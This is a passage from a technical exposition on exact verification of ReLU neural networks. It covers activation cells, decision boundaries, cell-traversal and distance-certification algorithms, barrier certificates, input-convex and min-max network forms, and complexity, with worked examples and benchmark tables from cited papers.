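| off, on | x ≤ 0, −x ≤ −1/2 | 5/8 − x | (1, 1) | 0 ≤ −1/2, so the cell is empty |

All four patterns have certificates, so f is nonnegative on X. The last pattern is impossible because no number is both at most 0 and at least 1/2. It also has a nonnegativity certificate, since weight 1 on x ≤ 0 gives 5/8 − x ≥ 5/8. Every empty cell has a nonnegativity certificate when X bounds each coordinate from both sides, so a verifier could then look only for certificates of that kind.

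### Where the boundary runs

The same affine formulas locate the decision boundary. Within a cell, f is zero where cᵀx + d = 0. If c is not zero, this equation describes a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the boundary inside the cell is either empty or a piece of that hyperplane. If c is zero, f equals d throughout the cell, so the cell contains no boundary unless d is also zero, in which case the whole cell belongs to the boundary. For example, lowering the ramp example by 1/8 makes f zero on all of [−1, 0].

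Two linear programs distinguish these cases by computing the minimum p and the maximum P of f over the part of the cell inside X.

- If p > 0 or P < 0, the boundary misses this part of the cell.
- If p < 0 < P, the boundary crosses it, with points of both classes on either side.
- If exactly one of p and P is zero, the boundary only touches it, at a corner, along an edge or across a whole wall.
- If p = P = 0, f is zero on all of it.

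For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1/2 on the square [−1, 1]². The two neurons switch on at the axes, so the cells are the four quadrants of the square.

| x₁ | x₂ | f on the cell | Minimum | Maximum | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2) |
| on | off | x₁ − 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | from (1/2, −1) to (1/2, 0) |
| off | on | x₂ − 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | from (0, 1/2) to (−1, 1/2) |
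| off | off | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | none |

The three pieces join end to end because f is continuous. They form a path that rises from the bottom edge of the square, crosses the top-right quadrant diagonally and leaves through the left edge.

In *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) count the pieces of a trained network's boundary without visiting the cells one by one. They write the network as a difference F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of a list of affine functions. This is always possible because ReLU(p − n) = max(p, n) − n, so applying ReLU to a difference of two such maxima gives another such difference. The boundary is where F = G, so each piece is a place where the largest function changes from one on F's list to one on G's. In the example above, F = max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) and G = 1/2, and the three pieces are where x₁, x₂ and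 x₁ + x₂ equal 1/2.

Piwek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons each to separate two interlocking spirals in the plane. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training | Boundary pieces | All affine pieces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.60% |
| With random noise added to inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% |
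| With adversarial examples | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% |

Networks trained with noise or adversarial examples had simpler boundaries and withstood noise better, and Piwek and colleagues argue that training should aim for simple boundaries directly. But these networks also had fewer affine pieces in total, and the boundary crosses about a fifth of the pieces in all three trained networks. The training methods therefore seem to have simplified the whole function, not the boundary in particular. The experiments use only two-dimensional inputs because the counting method becomes impractical as the input dimension and depth grow.

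### Walking from cell to cell

Testing every pattern is wasteful because most patterns are impossible. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) describe a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Only 91 of its 2²⁰ (more than a million) patterns occur in the square [−1, 1]².

The algorithm starts from an input in X and finds its cell. It then flips one neuron in the cell's on/off pattern and solves a linear program to check whether the new cell contains a point of X. If so, the new cell joins a queue. After trying every neuron, the algorithm takes the next cell from the queue and repeats this, skipping patterns it has already tried. It stops when the queue is empty.

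For a network with one hidden layer, this search finds every cell because a straight line connects any two cells through a chain of neighbours. The line joins a point inside one cell to a point inside the other, and it stays in X because X is convex. If it passes through a place where several walls meet, moving one endpoint slightly makes it cross them one at a time. Each crossing then flips one neuron and leads to a neighbouring cell. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves coverage this way. Two neurons can flip together if their walls coincide, but this happens only for exceptional choices of weights.

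A finished search also reduces the certificates needed to one nonnegativity certificate for each cell it found and one infeasibility certificate for each flip that led to no cell. The patterns it never tried need no separate certificates, because the search reaches every cell.

In deeper networks, the wall of a neuron in a later layer can bend. For example, a second-layer neuron with input ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1/2 switches on along the three-piece path found above, which changes direction wherever it meets a first-layer wall. Flipping a first-layer neuron therefore changes the inequalities of all later layers. Xu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both handle this by working one layer at a time. They first find the cells that the first layer creates in X. Inside each cell, the second-layer walls are flat, so the same search can divide it further, and the process repeats for each later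 layer. Before each search, linear programs identify the walls that cut the current cell, and the search flips only the neurons with those walls. In a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, Xu and colleagues found 20 first-layer cells, which the second layer divided into 41.

AffineLens, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, also solves one more linear program for each cell to find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it. A positive radius proves that the cell has an interior. The work grows quickly with the input dimension, as their cell counts show. For trained networks with one hidden layer, the number of cells in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ was as follows.

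| Hidden neurons | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

Wei and colleagues spread the work over the many cores of two server processors, but they still name the number of cells and the repeated linear programs as the main obstacles to handling larger networks.

Many verification questions concern a small region, which may meet few cells. A search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but a proof of safety has to account for every cell in the region. Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons on 50 images. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, they found counterexamples for 11 images and proved the other 39 safe. With changes of up to 0.05, many counterexamples were in the same cell as the original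 image, but for some images the search went through more than 10,000 cells before finding one. On the 300-neuron aircraft-advisory networks, the search found a counterexample in the first cell for every network that violated either of two safety properties. For a third property, it had to search up to about 10,000 cells to find counterexamples for most of the violating networks.

### The distance to the boundary

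Checking a fixed region X gives a yes-or-no answer. We can also compute the distance from an input x₀ to the decision boundary, which is the radius of the largest ball around x₀ in which the class stays the same. For each cell, we minimise ‖x − x₀‖ over the points of the cell where f = 0. This is a linear program if the norm is the largest absolute entry or the sum of absolute entries, and a convex quadratic program if it is Euclidean length. The distance to the whole boundary is the smallest of these minima.

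In the two-dimensional example, the boundary point nearest the origin is (1/4, 1/4), which lies on the diagonal piece at distance 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354. The other two pieces are at distance 1/2.

A single cell is sometimes enough to find the exact distance from x₀ to the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from x₀ to the nearest wall of its cell with the distance to the hyperplane where the cell's formula for f is zero. Both distances come from the dual-norm formula for affine functions. If the hyperplane is closer, its distance is exact, because no other cell is that near. If a wall is closer, the distance to the wall is only a lower bound. From (1/5, 1/5), the diagonal line is about 0.071 away and the walls are 0.2 away, so 0.071 is exact. From (1/20, 1/20), the walls are 0.05 away and the line is 0.283 away, so the test gives only a lower bound of 0.05.

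Ordinary training produces cells too small for this test to guarantee much. Croce and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes both the cell walls and the decision boundary away from the training points. On some datasets, the test then gave the exact distance for up to 99 per cent of test points.

When the first cell is not enough, the search has to continue into its neighbours. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, an algorithm that keeps a list of walls and boundary pieces sorted by distance from x₀ and repeatedly removes the nearest item. If the item is a wall, GeoCert enters the cell on the other side and adds that cell's walls and boundary piece to the list. If it is a boundary piece, the search ends, because any straight path from x₀ to a closer boundary point would pass through walls that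 are closer still, and GeoCert has already crossed all of those.

In our example, the list for the point (1/20, 1/20) starts with two walls at distance 0.05 and the diagonal piece at 0.283. Crossing the two walls adds the other two boundary pieces, both at 0.453, and the walls of the bottom-left quadrant, at 0.071. That quadrant contains no boundary, so the nearest remaining item is the diagonal piece, and the exact distance to the decision boundary is 0.283.

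At every step, the distance of the nearest item on the list is a proven lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so GeoCert gives a useful answer even if stopped early. Jordan and colleagues also reduce the number of cells it visits by using an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. A wall where the margin is still large must be far from the boundary, so GeoCert can leave it until later.

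They tested GeoCert on 1,000 images of the digits 1 and 7. They compared it with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that represents each on-or-off choice with a 0-or-1 variable, and Fast-Lip, an incomplete method that bounds how quickly the output can change. The table shows average distances and times per image.

| Layer sizes | Norm | Exact distance | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
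|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-10-50-10-2 | largest entry | 0.175 | 0.092 | 1.453 s | 0.771 s |
| 784-10-50-10-2 | Euclidean | 1.414 | 0.905 | 2.816 s | 1.972 s |
| 784-20-20-2 | largest entry | 0.190 | 0.116 | 4.924 s | 0.797 s |
| 784-20-20-2 | Euclidean | 1.533 | 1.124 | 6.958 s | 4.466 s |

Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second, but the lower bound it proved was only 53 to 73 per cent of the true distance. Mixed-integer programming was faster than GeoCert in every row, so searching cell by cell was not the quickest way to find the exact distance, even for these small networks.

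On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image, but GeoCert proved larger distances. For five randomly chosen images, it proved distances between 1.356 and 2.499, while mixed-integer programming proved 1 or 2. Part of this lead arises because the mixed-integer solver tested only radii that double each time (0.5, 1, 2, 4). Exact distances also show how much attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. For a set of digit images, the Euclidean distances that GeoCert found were on average 31.6 per cent smaller than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the class.

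Xu and colleagues instead find the distance with their ordinary search. Each time the search reaches a closer boundary point, they shrink the search region to exclude everything farther away than that point.

### Conditions along the boundary

Some control problems concern what happens on the decision boundary itself. Suppose a system's state x moves with velocity ẋ = v(x). A barrier certificate is a function h for which the set S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory that starts in S leaves it. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Engineers often train a neural network to serve as h, and they must then check that it has these properties.

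A trajectory can leave S only through the boundary h = 0. Within one cell, h(x) = cᵀx + d, so h changes along a trajectory at the rate cᵀv(x). Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that trajectories never leave S exactly when

cᵀv(x) ≥ 0 at every point x of every boundary piece.

Here a piece counts only if its dimension is one less than that of the state space, so cells that the boundary touches only at a corner or an edge are excluded. The theorem assumes that h is positive in the interior of S and zero exactly on the boundary of S.

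The condition is necessary because if cᵀv(x) is negative somewhere on a piece, it is also negative nearby in the interior of that piece, since v is continuous, and a trajectory that starts there leaves S at once. Sufficiency is harder to prove because the proof must handle the corners where several pieces meet. It uses a theorem about the directions in which a trajectory can move without leaving a set. The new condition needs at most one check per cell, whereas an exact method from 2023 had to check every combination of cells that meet at the boundary, up to 2ⁿ − 1 for n cells with a common point.

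To apply the condition, let h(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), the negative of the function in the two-dimensional example, and let the system be ẋ = −x, which moves every state straight towards the origin. On the diagonal piece, c = (−1, −1), so cᵀv(x) = x₁ + x₂ = 1/2. On the other two pieces, cᵀv(x) equals x₁ and x₂ respectively, and both values are 1/2. Since cᵀv(x) is positive on all three pieces, no trajectory leaves S.

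The verification algorithm visits only cells that contain a boundary piece. It starts with one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it is close to the boundary. It then follows the boundary from cell to cell, using a linear program for each wall to check whether the current piece reaches it. To check a piece's dimension, the algorithm minimises and maximises each inequality over the piece. Inequalities whose minimum and maximum agree hold with equality everywhere on the piece, and their rank gives its dimension. If the boundary is connected, the algorithm finds every piece.

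If v is linear, minimising cᵀv(x) on each piece is a linear program, so Farkas multipliers can prove the result. For nonlinear systems, Ren and colleagues first run a local optimiser, and a negative value disproves the certificate. Otherwise they call dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities that either proves that no violation exists or reports a possible violation within a small numerical tolerance. If it reports a possible violation, the certificate is neither proved nor disproved. The cells are exact for both kinds of system, but linear programming alone gives an exact answer only for linear systems.

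The same pieces are also enough to decide whether the conditions on initial and unsafe states hold. If the set of unsafe states is connected, does not intersect the boundary and has at least one point outside S, then all of it lies outside S.

The experiments covered 24 networks for four systems. The method proved 17 of them correct and disproved the other seven.

| System | Dimension | Networks | Disproved | Shortest time (hidden layers) | Longest time (hidden layers) |
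|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3, nonlinear | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.89 s (32) | 774.27 s (96-96) |
| Complex, nonlinear | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5.29 s (32) | 19,686.48 s (96-96) |
| Linear4d, linear | 4 | 7 | 2 | 7.84 s (8-8) | 22,571.44 s (24-24) |
| Decay, nonlinear | 6 | 4 | 2 | 347.72 s (8-8) | 31,112.56 s (12-12) |

The 2023 method verified only five of the 24, all for Arch3, and either returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest. Where it finished, it was slower than the new method except on one network of 128 neurons, where it took 198 seconds and the new method took 205.

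The number of neurons does not predict these times well. The slowest Decay network has only 24 neurons but took more than eight and a half hours, about 40 times as long as the 192-neuron Arch3 network. The nonlinear solver cannot fully explain this, because Linear4d needs only linear programs and its 48-neuron network still took more than six hours. As with the counts from AffineLens, adding input dimensions can increase the running time far more than adding neurons does.

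## For which networks are a few linear programs enough?

Checking a network cell by cell can take millions of linear programs. If the margin function f is convex, a single linear program is enough, however many cells the network has. If f is the minimum of several convex functions, one program per function is enough. In principle every ReLU network's margin function has this second form, but for many networks the list of convex functions is far too long to write down.

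### Averaging the pieces

Suppose f is the maximum of finitely many affine functions,

f(x) = max(ℓ₁(x), …, ℓ_J(x)), where ℓⱼ(x) = cⱼᵀx + dⱼ.

A function f that is the maximum of affine pieces ℓ₁, …, ℓ_J is convex. A weighted average of the pieces, θ₁ℓ₁ + … + θ_Jℓ_J with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is never larger than f. So if some weighted average is nonnegative on a nonempty polyhedron X = {x : Ax ≤ b}, then f is too. Farkas' lemma gives the converse, that if f is nonnegative on X, then so is some weighted average of its pieces.

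To derive this, add a variable t and consider all pairs (x, t) with

Ax ≤ b and cⱼᵀx − t ≤ −dⱼ for every j.

The second group of inequalities means that t ≥ f(x). So f is nonnegative on X exactly when t is nonnegative on this polyhedron. Since t is an affine function of (x, t), the affine form of the lemma applies. It gives multipliers λ ≥ 0 for the first group and θ ≥ 0 for the second, with

Aᵀλ + Σⱼ θⱼcⱼ = 0, Σⱼ θⱼ = 1 and Σⱼ θⱼdⱼ − bᵀλ ≥ 0.

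The middle equation comes from the coefficient of t and makes θ a set of averaging weights. The other two conditions mean that λ is an ordinary Farkas certificate for the averaged function.

For example, let f(x) = max(x + 1/4, −x + 1/4) on X = [−1, 1]. The first piece is −3/4 at x = −1 and the second is −3/4 at x = 1, so neither is nonnegative on X. Their average with equal weights is the constant 1/4, which proves that f ≥ 1/4. With weight θ on the first piece and 1 − θ on the second, the average is (2θ − 1)x + 1/4, which is nonnegative on X exactly when 3/8 ≤ θ ≤ 5/8.

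The points where f is negative form a convex set, and f is nonnegative on X when X does not meet that set. The averaged function is nonnegative on X and negative on the convex set, so the hyperplane where it equals zero separates the two.

In practice, we minimise t over the polyhedron of pairs (x, t). This gives the exact minimum of f on X and either a certificate or a counterexample. The dual program has n + 1 equations for n inputs, so some optimal solution has at most n + 1 positive multipliers, counting θ and λ together. The certificate therefore needs at most n + 1 pieces of f, however many f has.

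Werner (2017), in *On Coordinate Minimization of Convex Piecewise-Affine Functions*, treats the case without constraints on x, where the average must be a constant. One of his examples is

f(x) = max(x₂ − x₃, x₃ − x₁, x₁ − x₂).

Equal weights on the three pieces give the zero function, so f is nonnegative everywhere. The same example shows why a verifier should solve the linear program properly rather than adjust one variable at a time. At the point (2, 1, 0), f = 1 and no change to a single variable lowers it, although the minimum of f is 0. Such a search can stop there, which would wrongly suggest that f − 1/2 is never negative.

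### Networks that are convex by design

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced networks whose output is always a convex function of the input. The first hidden layer is an ordinary one. Each later layer computes

hₗ = ReLU(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + Sₗx + bₗ),

where Wₗ has no negative entries. The output rᵀhₘ + sᵀx + r₀ likewise has r ≥ 0. The direct connections from the input, Sₗ and s, may have either sign. Convexity follows layer by layer, because a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and applying ReLU, which is convex and never decreases, keeps it convex. To train such a network, one can set any negative entry of Wₗ or r to zero after each training step.

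The output is a maximum of affine functions, but there may be too many to list. Amos and colleagues avoid the list with a linear program that has one variable per neuron:

minimise rᵀhₘ + sᵀx + r₀ subject to Ax ≤ b, hₗ ≥ 0 and hₗ ≥ Wₗhₗ₋₁ + Sₗx + bₗ.

The program allows each hₗ to be larger than the value the network computes. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, prove that this cannot lower the minimum. For a fixed x, the first-layer variables are at least as large as the true values. Since later weights are nonnegative, larger inputs to a layer cannot make its outputs smaller, so every later variable, and therefore the output, is also at least as large as its true value. The true values satisfy all the constraints, so the minimum is exact.

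A single negative weight can make this argument fail. In the ramp example, f(x) = 1/8 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), the second neuron has output weight −1. That neuron's variable could increase without limit, so the program's minimum would be −∞. Upper bounds on the neurons prevent this but do not restore exactness in general. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary network and an input-convex one, each with two hidden layers of four neurons, to approximate x² on [−2, 2]. Even with upper bounds on each neuron, the linear program underestimated the ordinary network's output. For the input-convex network, it gave the exact output at every grid point.

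Amos and colleagues considered the linear program impractical for large networks, because solvers must handle a variable for every neuron and cannot use the GPUs that evaluate networks quickly. They preferred an approach that builds on the bundle method, which finds affine pieces of f as needed. Evaluating f and its slope at a point gives one piece. The method minimises the maximum of the pieces found so far, evaluates f at the minimiser to get another piece, and repeats. Since that maximum never exceeds f, its minimum is a lower bound on the minimum of f. Once the bound is nonnegative, a weighted average of the pieces already found is a certificate.

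A network need not satisfy the sign condition to be convex. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that with one hidden layer, every convex ReLU network has an equivalent input-convex network of the same size. With two hidden layers this fails. Their counterexample puts h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and computes

f(x) = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − 1) + ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 1/2).

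Whenever the first term is positive, so is the second, so f equals max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 1/2, h₁ + 2h₂ − 3/2). This function is convex despite the weight of −1, but no input-convex network with two layers of two neurons computes it. The linear program is still exact for this network because raising h₁ or h₂ never lowers f. Gagneux and colleagues also give a procedure that checks whether a trained network is convex by comparing the slopes of each pair of neighbouring pieces. The procedure is practical only for small networks.

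### Proofs for one class only

Convexity makes only one of the two sign questions easy. To prove f ≤ 0 on X, we need the maximum of f. A convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. Liu and colleagues use the network's values at all of them to build the best possible concave upper bound. This is feasible when the network has a few inputs, but not when the inputs are the 784 pixels of a digit image. Replacing f with −f does not help, because the two are both convex only if f is affine.

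For some classifiers, proofs for one class are all that anyone needs. A spammer wants a filter to accept spam as ordinary mail, and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. If f is positive for spam, the filter's owner needs to prove only that f stays positive near a given spam message. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, design classifiers for this situation. A feature-convex classifier has the form f(x) = g(φ(x)), where g is an input-convex network and φ is a fixed map that changes at most L times as fast as its input. For an input x₀ with f(x₀) > 0, the class stays the same at every distance less than

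f(x₀) / (L‖∇g(φ(x₀))‖\*).

If φ leaves the input unchanged, this is the distance formula for an affine function, applied to the tangent of f at x₀. It gives a valid lower bound because a convex function never falls below its tangent. But it uses only one piece of f, so it can greatly underestimate the true distance. For example, max(x + 1/4, −x + 1/4) is at least the average of its two pieces, which is 1/4, so it is positive everywhere and has no decision boundary. At x₀ = 1/10, however, the tangent is x + 1/4 and the formula gives a distance of 0.35.

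Computing the tangent takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For images of the digits 3 and 8, this took 1.6 milliseconds per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds layer by layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, took 6.1 seconds to check one radius. That check used a different network, which Pfrommer and colleagues had kept small so that the verifier could finish.

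The restriction to convex functions reduces accuracy only slightly on digits but may reduce it more on harder images. Without φ, the points assigned to the second class always form a convex set. The digit classifier was right on 99.0 per cent of test images. Accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs was 68.0 per cent, even with a map φ that also supplies each pixel's distance from the dataset's average colour. Competing methods that also give certificates reached between 61.6 and 76.1 per cent. Pfrommer and colleagues show that some input-convex network classifies every training image of a cat or dog correctly, but the network they trained without φ was right on only 73.4 per cent of those images. They leave finding such a network as an open problem.

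### Minimum of maxima

The ramp example is not convex, because its graph flattens again at x = 1/2. We can still write it with two convex functions:

f(x) = min(max(1/8, x + 1/8), 5/8).

This is a min-max form, and in general it looks like

f(x) = minᵢ gᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) = maxⱼ ℓᵢⱼ(x)

and each ℓᵢⱼ is affine. The minimum of several numbers is nonnegative exactly when all of them are. So f is nonnegative on X exactly when every outer term gᵢ is, and each gᵢ is convex. One linear program per outer term therefore decides the sign, and a complete proof consists of one weighted average for each. Dolgopolik (2023), in *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions*, states the same fact geometrically: the set where f ≤ 0 is the union of the convex sets where gᵢ ≤ 0.

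For the ramp example, the proof has two parts.

| Outer term | A nonnegative average | Minimum on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| max(1/8, x + 1/8) | weight 1 on 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5/8 | the term itself | 5/8 |

In the first row, any weight θ up to 1/8 on x + 1/8 also works, since the average is 1/8 + θx. The proof needs no cells or impossible patterns. The function 1 − |x| from the discussion of convex regions is similar. It equals min(1 − x, 1 + x), and both of these functions are nonnegative on [−1, 1], although 1 − |x| has no single certificate there.

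Every ReLU network has a min-max form. To find it, take the difference f = F − G that Piwek and colleagues used to count boundary pieces, with F = maxⱼ Fⱼ and G = max_k G_k for affine functions Fⱼ and G_k. Subtracting the largest G_k gives the smallest difference, so

f = min_k (F − G_k) = min_k maxⱼ (Fⱼ − G_k).

In the ramp example, F = max(1/8, x + 1/8) and G = max(0, x − 1/2). The formula gives the outer terms max(1/8, x + 1/8) and max(5/8 − x, 5/8). We can drop 5/8 − x from the second term because it exceeds 5/8 only for negative x, where the first term is smaller. Dolgopolik quotes Gorokhovik and Zorko's theorem that the functions with a min-max form are exactly the piecewise affine ones.

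In a network with one hidden layer, F − G has few outer terms when few neurons have negative output weights. If there are q such neurons, each contributes either zero or its input to G, whichever is larger, so G is the maximum of 2^q affine functions, one for each subset of these neurons. F does not need to be expanded this way, because the neurons with positive output weights form an input-convex network. The sign question therefore takes at most 2^q linear programs, each with one variable per input and one per positive neuron. A network with 1,000 positive neurons and five negative ones takes at most 32 programs, although its neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁵ on-off patterns. With 500 neurons of each sign, the bound of 2⁵⁰⁰ programs is too large to be useful, and ordinary training does nothing to keep q small.

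Depth makes the lists longer because the sum of a maximum over p functions and a maximum over q functions is a maximum over pq sums, and every neuron in a later layer adds up many such terms. Some of this growth is unavoidable. The function |x₁| + … + |xₙ| needs only 2n neurons, but it has a different slope for each combination of signs of the inputs, and each of these 2ⁿ affine functions must appear in any min-max form. For n = 20, the network has 40 neurons and the form has at least 1,048,576 affine functions. A long min-max form does not by itself make the sign question hard. This network is input-convex, so one linear program with 60 variables finds its minimum.

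### Lifting to probability distributions

Anderson and colleagues avoid converting ordinary networks by training functions that are already in min-max form, with m outer terms of n affine functions each. To find the exact minimum of such a function f over a convex region X, they minimise the expected value of f over all probability distributions on X. This gives the same minimum, because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value. The expected value is linear in the distribution, so the nonconvex problem becomes a convex one with infinitely many variables.

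A distribution with at most m points is enough, one for each outer term. Let wᵢ be the probability of point i and let uᵢ be wᵢ times the point. For a polyhedron X, the problem becomes the linear program

minimise η₁ + … + ηₘ subject to cᵢⱼᵀuᵢ + dᵢⱼwᵢ ≤ ηᵢ for all i and j, Auᵢ ≤ wᵢb for all i, w ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₘ = 1.

If w₁ is positive in the solution, then f is smallest at u₁/w₁, and the same holds for the other pairs uᵢ, wᵢ. If f is negative there, the point is a counterexample. The theorem also covers balls and other convex regions. It assumes that X is bounded and that the dual problem satisfies a version of Slater's condition. The reformulation of the dual also assumes that no affine function in an outer term is redundant.

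We can get the same answer without the lifting. For fixed probabilities, the best point for outer term i minimises gᵢ over X. If pᵢ is the minimum value, the whole program reduces to minimising w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ, which puts all the probability on the smallest pᵢ. In the ramp example, p₁ = 1/8 and p₂ = 5/8, so w₁ = 1. We can therefore find each pᵢ by solving a separate, much smaller program. For 784 pixels and 15 outer terms, the lifted program has 11,760 variables for the points alone, while each separate program has 785. The separate programs can also run in parallel, and a search for counterexamples can stop at the first negative pᵢ.

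Anderson and colleagues consider a formulation with the index i as an integer variable, but set it aside as inefficient in general. However, the index has only m possible values, so trying them all takes m linear programs. They do not compare the lifting with this approach in their experiments. The lifting has a clearer use when the distribution is of interest. For example, one can add constraints on its moments, such as its mean, which would link the outer terms.

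One of their two experiments concerns a car approaching an intersection while another car crosses its path. They trained a min-max controller with m = n = 10 to imitate a hand-written one on 500 simulated trajectories. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of both cars. They proved that the controlled car brakes at every state in a four-dimensional box where the other car is approaching or inside the intersection. This does not prove that the car always stops in time, which would also require checking how the state changes over time. With ten outer terms and four inputs, ten linear programs with five variables each would have been enough for the same result.

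The other experiment distinguishes the digit 3 from the digit 8, with m = n = 15. Checking one radius around one image took an average of 0.48 seconds for the min-max classifier and 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN. The min-max classifier also had larger certified distances. However, the two methods certified different models. α,β-CROWN checked an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the smallest that matched the min-max model's accuracy on unaltered images. The ordinary network was trained with adversarial changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and the min-max model with changes of up to 0.05. The experiment therefore compares two ways of building and certifying a classifier, not the two verifiers on the same function. Anderson and colleagues leave the efficient conversion of ordinary networks to future work.

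### Maximum of minima

Exchanging the two operations gives a max-min form. The ramp example is also

f(x) = max(1/8, min(x + 1/8, 5/8)).

Upper bounds are now easier to prove than lower bounds. To prove f ≤ 5/8, we check that each of the two outer terms is at most 5/8 on X. Each term is a minimum of affine functions and therefore concave, so one linear program finds its maximum.

Proving a lower bound takes more work, because different outer terms may keep f nonnegative in different parts of X. If f is negative at a point, then every outer term contains at least one affine function that is negative there. To rule this out, we can show that for every way of choosing one function from each outer term, no point of X makes all the chosen functions negative. In the ramp example there are two choices, {1/8, x + 1/8} and {1/8, 5/8}, and both are ruled out because 1/8 is never negative. Each choice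 corresponds to a maximum of affine functions, so checking them all amounts to rewriting the max-min form as a min-max form. With M outer terms of two functions each, there are 2^M choices.

The amount of computation a proof needs therefore depends on both the form of f and the sign to be proved. In the table, every inner list has J affine functions.

| Form of f | To prove f ≥ 0 | To prove f ≤ 0 |
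|---|---|---|
| one maximum | 1 program | J programs |
| minimum of m maxima | m programs | up to J^m programs |
| maximum of M minima | up to J^M programs | M programs |

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier for networks built in max-min form, called two-level lattice networks. Such a network has N affine functions and M sets that select which of them enter each minimum. All M minima draw on the same N functions, which allows a shortcut for lower bounds. To prove f ≥ a, the verifier considers the N hyperplanes where the affine functions equal a. These cut the input space into regions, and within each region the same functions are below a throughout. A region inside X contains a counterexample exactly when each of the M sets includes at least one function that is below a there.

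In n dimensions, N hyperplanes divide the space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For fixed n, this grows roughly like Nⁿ/n!. With 64 functions and two inputs, the bound is 2,081 regions, while choosing one function from each of 64 pairs would give 2⁶⁴ combinations. The advantage shrinks as the input dimension grows, and with 64 functions and 15 inputs the bound is more than 10¹⁴ regions.

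The program starts in one region and crosses hyperplanes to reach its neighbours, much like the cell searches described earlier. But these hyperplanes are flat everywhere, so the program doesn't need to work layer by layer. It splits the regions that are the same number of crossings from the starting region among many processors, and stops if it finds a counterexample.

Ferlez and colleagues compared it with three verifiers for general networks on 240 two-input lattice networks, with N = M between 8 and 64. Each tool had 300 seconds per question. The table shows the results with four processor cores.

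| Verifier | Questions settled | Fast BATLLNN's average speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times |

Fast BATLLNN needed 17 seconds in total. With 24 cores, it was still at least 435 times faster on average than each of the others. But the test bench contains only the kind of network Fast BATLLNN was built for. The largest networks have 16,384 neurons but encode only 64 affine functions of two variables. Fast BATLLNN works with those functions directly, while the other tools had to analyse the neurons. The other tools also had to read "flattened" versions of the networks, which have many extra connections of weight zero and which Ferlez and colleagues describe as highly suboptimal.

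Two further experiments tested how Fast BATLLNN scales. With N = M = 64, it answered every question for random networks with up to 30 inputs, far better than expected from the bound on the number of regions. About half of the questions concerned the easy direction, and Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random networks stop getting harder beyond a certain dimension. With 15 inputs, timeouts generally increased as N = M rose from 16 to 512.

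Ferlez and colleagues do not consider how to convert an ordinary deep network into lattice form, or how much larger this would make it. They argue that the speed probably makes the conversion worthwhile, and that engineers can avoid converting by designing controllers as lattice networks from the start.

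## How hard is the exact question for a general network?

When a network is written in a short min-max form, a few linear programs decide its sign, but most networks do not come in that form. For an arbitrary ReLU network, no known method decides whether f ≥ 0 on X in time polynomial in the network's size, and complexity theory gives strong evidence that none exists. Complexity theory also explains why a counterexample is easy to check while a proof of safety may be extremely long.

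### Short counterexamples and long proofs

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

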